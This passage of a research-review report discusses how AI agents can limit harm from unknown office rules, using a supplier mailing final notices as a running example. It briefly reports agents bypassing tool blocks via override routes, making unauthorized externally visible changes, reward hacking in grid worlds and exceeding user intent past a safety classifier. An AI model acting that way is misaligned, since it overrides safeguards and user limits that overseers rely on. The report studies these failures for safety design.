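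Skills have had larger effects on completion. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks. Skills that people had prepared raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. This probably overstates the typical benefit, because the researchers dropped candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. When three of the combinations wrote their own skills first, their success rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower than with no skills. Some of these skills contained wrong guidance stated with confidence, and the agents never opened others.

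Finding the right skill is a separate problem. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and made the search progressively harder. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Skills available to the agent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Skills prepared for the task, with an order to load them all | 55.4% |
| The same skills, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% |
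| The same skills mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search of about 34,000 skills, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same search without the right ones | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

Even when its folder held only the right skills, the model loaded all of them in only 49% of runs. Two weaker models did worse when the collection they searched lacked the right skills than when they had no skills at all. A supplier that files its exceptions among hundreds of other documents should therefore name the page in the instruction or have the harness load it automatically.

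The evidence from inside companies is mostly about what staff think of skills. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 skills at Yahoo, where Bakal works. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. These estimates don't show whether agents broke fewer of Yahoo's rules.

There is even less evidence for shared memories. PRAXIS comes close, since it shows later agents the rules that earlier practice produced, but none of these studies tested a memory that a whole office contributes to. Such a memory could spread mistakes as well as rules. If one agent wrongly noted that the pub had paid, every later agent might send it letters.

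### What goes wrong with written rules

A written rule can go out of date, and an agent may keep following it. Google's Team Agent treated old notes as current, and coding agents do much the same with instruction files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated file in about 90% of choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that matched the actual code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

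That remedy takes very little effort, but it works only where the agent can check the document against a more current source. An agent could compare the supplier's page with the customer database and see that the pub is no longer insolvent. It couldn't check the handshake deal that way, so that entry needs the name of someone who can confirm it and a date for asking them.

Exceptions are also easy to leave out when someone writes a practice down as a procedure. In SkillsBench, skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Li and colleagues traced the problem to skills that prescribed one "correct" method without saying when it didn't apply or offering a simpler alternative. A skill for collecting late debts could have the same fault if its author described the usual three letters but forgot to mention that some customers never get the third.

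Writing the exceptions down creates a different risk, because an agent under pressure may use one that doesn't apply. In 63 of the 178 violations that the judge examined in Unfinished-Bench, the agent took an emergency or override route, usually after the tool had blocked the normal one. Whoever writes an exception to a safeguard should therefore specify who may invoke it. It would be safer still if the tool required that person's approval.

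Long documents also have drawbacks. In SkillsBench, scores rose 19 to 21.5 points on tasks with short or standard-length skills, but only 0.7 points on tasks with comprehensive documentation. Tasks with four or more skills improved about half as much as those with fewer. The tasks differed in other ways, so length may not be the whole explanation, but irrelevant instructions do draw the model's attention away from relevant ones.

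This makes it hard to act on the main lesson of Unfinished-Bench, which is that agents keep a rule best when the user states it. No user can state every rule in every request. A sensible compromise is to keep the full list in one place and copy only the relevant entries into each instruction. For the final notices, the harness could add the twelve relevant lines whenever somebody asks for that job. Nobody has tested this exact arrangement with office rules, and it depends on the harness picking the right entries.

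Software can enforce some rules even when the model doesn't follow them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in an instruction file into automatic checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. The supplier could likewise have its mailing software reject any final notice addressed to the caterer. A rule about "disputed" invoices would be much harder to automate.

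### What employees are willing to hand over

All of this assumes that the people who know the rules will share them. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 61 professionals in sales, marketing, human resources and management. Each handled a simulated case from their own field. Salespeople, for example, dealt with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than they could approve. The participants explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues, and a language model turned the material into a draft skill. The researchers then asked each participant for permission to put the draft in a company repository, where either human professionals or AI systems would use it.

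Most people agreed to share their skill, whether it was for humans (30 of 31) or for AI (23 of 30). The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but it rests on only eight refusals.

People asked to share their knowledge with AI expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them than the other group did (4.07 versus 3.10 on a seven-point scale). Five of them worried about being replaced, and one asked for formal commitments that AI would not take over human roles. People in both groups feared that others would apply their knowledge out of context. Some in the AI group also doubted that a machine could judge nuance or feelings.

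Participants said they would be more willing to contribute if they received credit and could correct, restrict or withdraw their material later. Both conditions mattered more to the AI group. But some people wanted to remain anonymous, so an employer should let each contributor choose whether to be named.

Among those who agreed to share with AI, 65% released their conversations, while 87% each released their written reasoning and their finished work. This difference could be due to chance, though the human group showed a similar pattern. Participants described conversations as too personal, or too easy to misread without context. If the pattern is real, it makes unstated rules harder to find, because arrangements like the restaurant group's handshake deal may appear only in conversations.

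The experiment probably understates the reluctance in a real firm, because the participants had no jobs at stake and the cases didn't involve their own secrets. They could also refuse openly, while an employee whose manager asks her to write a skill may find it easier to agree and leave things out. For example, the supplier's salesman could write an excellent guide to negotiating with restaurants that doesn't mention the bar.

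## How can an agent limit the harm from rules it has not found?

The supplier's agent will start some jobs without knowing every rule that applies, however well it searches and asks. The salesman will not mention the bar, and it is not in any file. The agent can still act in ways that would do less damage if there is a rule it doesn't know about. Researchers studied this problem in simulated robots before language models could do office work. Some of their proposals change how the agent interprets its goal, and others penalize it for disturbing its surroundings.

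### Treating the goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into it. The paper proposes that the robot treat the function as evidence of what Alice wants, given the places she had in mind when she wrote it.

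Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote for features such as grass and dirt, and w a guess at the weights she really wants. Let φ̃ be the average features of the robot's behavior when it follows w̃ in the training environment. The robot rates each guess by

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible the guess was beforehand, w·φ̃ is how good the training behavior would be if the guess were right, and β is how skilled a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Dividing by it keeps a guess from being rated more likely just because it makes every behavior look good.

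The training map has no lava, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z(w), and every possible lava weight stays as plausible as it was at the start. The robot then draws a sample of guesses wᵢ and chooses the route ξ whose worst score is highest:

maximize over ξ: minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ).

Some of the guesses make lava terrible, so the robot goes around it.

In tests on small grid maps, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than literal ones. All the robots did worse when they relied on terrain labels from a classifier trained without examples of lava, partly because it could mistake lava for the target. The method also has an inherent drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would have to ask the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward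 Design* (2018) took up that idea. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other cautious methods, such as comparing each state's reward with a reference point.

At the supplier, this approach would help with accounts that look unlike those the office manager had in mind. If the agent sees an insolvency mark on the pub's account and has never handled one before, it should hold the letter. The bar's account looks like hundreds of others, so the method gives the agent no reason to hesitate. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that the method assumes the stated reward was right for the training environment, so it can't correct for a rule that was missing there too.

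### Penalizing lost options

Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty when the agent makes other states of the world harder to reach. The agent receives r − λd, where r is the reward for the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and d is the *relative reachability* measure:

d = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and S is the set of all states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is 1 if the agent is already at x and 0 if it can never get there. Pushing a box into a corner puts every state with the box elsewhere out of reach, so it incurs a larger penalty than pushing the box to one side. A simpler penalty that checked only whether the agent could return to the baseline was the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

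The choice of baseline matters a lot. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. In another, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The table shows what agents did under a version of the penalty that also accounts for how long it takes to reach a state.

| The agent compares the world with | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
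| How it was at the start | Takes the diner's sushi off the belt | Saves the vase |
| How it would be if the agent had never acted | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break |
| How it would be if the agent had skipped its last action | Leaves the sushi alone | Saves the vase |

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes any change in how well it could achieve them:

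R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s, Qᵢ measures how well the agent could then pursue auxiliary goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. Gains in this ability count as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off switch can better pursue almost any goal.

The auxiliary goals did not have to resemble what the designer wanted, and as few as five randomly generated ones were enough. The tests used five small grid worlds, with hazards such as a crate that could get stuck and a person the agent could bump into. An agent using the full method behaved as intended in all five, while an agent with no penalty did so in two.

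Neither method can be applied directly in an office. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact form of their method is impractical for anything more complex than a grid world. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the second method to language models. It uses scores from other evaluators and raises λ after each observed failure, so failures that nobody observes do not raise λ.

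*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models in older grid worlds without adding any penalty. In the box-pushing test, the models scored 6 to 10 points lower, out of about 45, on a hidden safety measure than on the visible reward. So general knowledge did not reliably keep them from trapping the box. However, the models saw only a grid of symbols with no explanation, and newer models may do better.

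### Why telling the wrong person barely registers

A final notice to the caterer does damage through what the caterer's lawyers learn from it, but it changes almost nothing that an office agent can observe. The outbox has one more message, and the agent can still do everything with the ledger that it could before. If the "state" consists of files and records, both penalties are therefore close to zero.

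A designer could count that as a change too. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) classifies tools by their consequences and puts sending an email in the same class as deleting data, because the sender can't make the recipients unread it. But this applies to all 400 letters. Suppose each letter is worth b and has a penalty of k. The agent sends it if b > λk, so it treats the caterer the same as an ordinary late payer. Raising λ therefore has no effect until it stops every letter at once. To stop only the caterer's, the agent would need to know what makes the caterer different, which is the rule it hasn't found.

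*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorized, and about half of those changes were visible outside the organization. For example, an agent asked to move a meeting might also send new invitations to outside partners. The overall rate is high partly because 45 of the tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and any change made before asking counted as a violation. The rate on the other tasks was 8.4%.

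### Narrow access

Withholding a tool from an agent prevents any breach that would require that tool, even if nobody knows the rule or would notice the breach. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's restraint, which Ji and colleagues found was barely affected by how far a mistake would spread. At PocketOS, a key that worked only for web addresses would have prevented the deletion. The supplier can prevent breaches of hidden rules about balances and credits by letting its agent read the ledger and prepare letters but not change balances or issue credits.

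However, all twelve exceptions concern sending final notices, the one thing this agent must be able to do. Permission to send them covers the caterer as well as everyone else. Narrower limits can help. Qadri and colleagues report that teams using Google's Team Agent could restrict its direct messages to people on a list, and that staff could add a #NoAgent tag to keep it from reading a message or document.

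The supplier could similarly let the agent write only to customers who have had a final notice before, 348 of the 400 in the earlier example. This would probably hold back the bar's letter even if nobody revealed the salesman's promise. It would not help with an exception that arose after the customer's last notice.

### Drafts and the people who check them

If the agent only drafts the letters, staff can strike names off the list before any are sent. The salesman could cross the bar off without explaining why. This protects only against rules that the reviewers know, so if only the office manager checks, the caterer's letter still goes out.

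People also stop reading carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which first reported that users approve 93% of permission prompts, calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 97%. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The command was refused by 13.6% of the testers. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, somebody who reviewed the supplier's 400 letters one by one would stop, on average, fewer than one of the twelve wrong ones.

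That comparison is rough because the testers were not working on their own projects, and an employee may recognize her firm's own branch more easily than a programmer recognizes a bad command. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval. Still, the drop over a session is a good reason to show staff one list instead of 400 prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests, although plans may contain more to object to.

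Anthropic's replacement is a second model that checks each risky action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user intended, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

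The supplier would have the same problem, but worse, because the office manager's instruction plainly covers every late customer. A checker that compares each letter with her instruction would approve the letter to the caterer. It can help catch breaches of general norms and actions beyond what the user requested, but it can't apply a local rule that nobody has given it.

### Undo and delay

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action completely. Somebody must have saved the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. A wrong ledger entry can meet all three, but a posted letter fails the third once the customer opens it.

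They also sorted 536 tools into five classes of reversibility. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115 were in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts, and one of the researchers, who reviewed a sample of 148 with AI help, agreed with only 75. In their tests, restoring a saved file could erase a colleague's later edits, so an agent should check for newer changes before it undoes anything.

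*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies a sent email as *compensable*, because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction may or may not be enough, depending on the recipient. An ordinary late payer may accept an apology, but the caterer's lawyers will keep the email. Whether the agent can repair the mistake therefore depends on the rule it hasn't found.

Few systems offer any undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the work fails. Breaking a hidden rule usually doesn't make the work fail, so it wouldn't trigger the reversal.

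For letters, a delay before sending is more useful than an undo afterwards. If the agent leaves letters in a tray for a day, anyone can withdraw one before it does any harm. This helps when a fact arrives late, as with the email from the baker's daughter, or when someone who looks through the tray knows a rule the agent has not found. If neither happens, the same letters go out a day later.

### Small first batches

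Suppose the agent posts 20 letters, chosen at random, and waits for complaints. The chance that none of them goes to one of the 12 protected customers is

(388/400) × (387/399) × … × (369/381) ≈ 54%.

So the first batch is more likely than not to look fine. The batch would need 88 letters to have a 95% chance of including at least one protected customer, and on average between two and three of those letters would be wrong.

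Small batches are much better at catching a mistake that affects many accounts, such as a misread date format, than at catching the twelve exceptions. If a quarter of all the letters were wrong, a batch of 20 would contain no wrong letters only about 0.3% of the time. Each exception has a different reason, so the supplier can't learn about the caterer's from the bar's complaint. A complaint helps only if the supplier then stops and reviews the rest of the list. It also has to arrive before the next batch goes out, and a hotel that owes 40 cents may never complain.

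Final notices to customers who have never had one are the best batch for staff to check but a bad batch to post first. If all twelve protected customers are among the 52 who have never had a final notice, 20 names picked at random from those 52 would include at least one protected customer 99.9% of the time, and 4.6 on average. The agent should therefore show staff the letters to those 20 as drafts, and post its first real letters to customers who have had final notices before.

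### Widening the agent's autonomy

The supplier could let the agent draft letters at first, then send friendly reminders, and only later send threats. Some Google employees whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed also thought an agent should earn autonomy step by step. This leaves open how long an agent must work without mistakes before it gets more autonomy.

After 300 independent runs without a violation, the supplier can be 95% confident only that the true violation rate is no higher than about 1%, which would mean four wrong letters in a mailing of 400. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

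In practice the evidence is weaker, because letters to the same customers every month aren't independent tests and the supplier can count only the violations it notices. If it notices half of them, the true rate could be 2%. Staff who trust the agent more will probably check less, so each further clean run is less informative. A new model or harness may also behave differently, so the supplier should not carry over the whole record after an update.

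Gradual autonomy therefore protects best against rules that come up often in the early, low-stakes work. Three hundred good reminders say little about threats.

### The cost of caution

An agent that sends nothing breaks none of these rules, but then 388 customers don't get a letter they should have had. Turner and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem, in which their agent never reached its goal when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of achieving the auxiliary goals, so the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which is negative.

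At the earlier figure of $2,000 each, the twelve wrong letters would cost the supplier $24,000. If each of the other 388 letters brings in more than $62, sending all 400 is still better than sending none.

People also switch off safeguards that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Better-chosen interruptions may help. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs to compare a rule that asked before every change with a guard that also considered what the agent had already read. The guard flagged all 29 of the attack actions they could identify, while the simpler rule flagged 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule made 1,895 requests and the guard made only nine more. But the guard caught the extra attacks only because it treated web visits as possible leaks, so the result doesn't show that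 such a guard would find a supplier's private arrangements.

For this mailing, a sensible compromise is to post in batches the 348 letters to customers who have had a notice before, and hold the other 52 as drafts for a day so that the owner, the sales and accounts staff and the lawyers can all look through them. About 40 customers would get their letters a day late. The baker's family, the pub and the caterer would still be at risk if they were among the 348.
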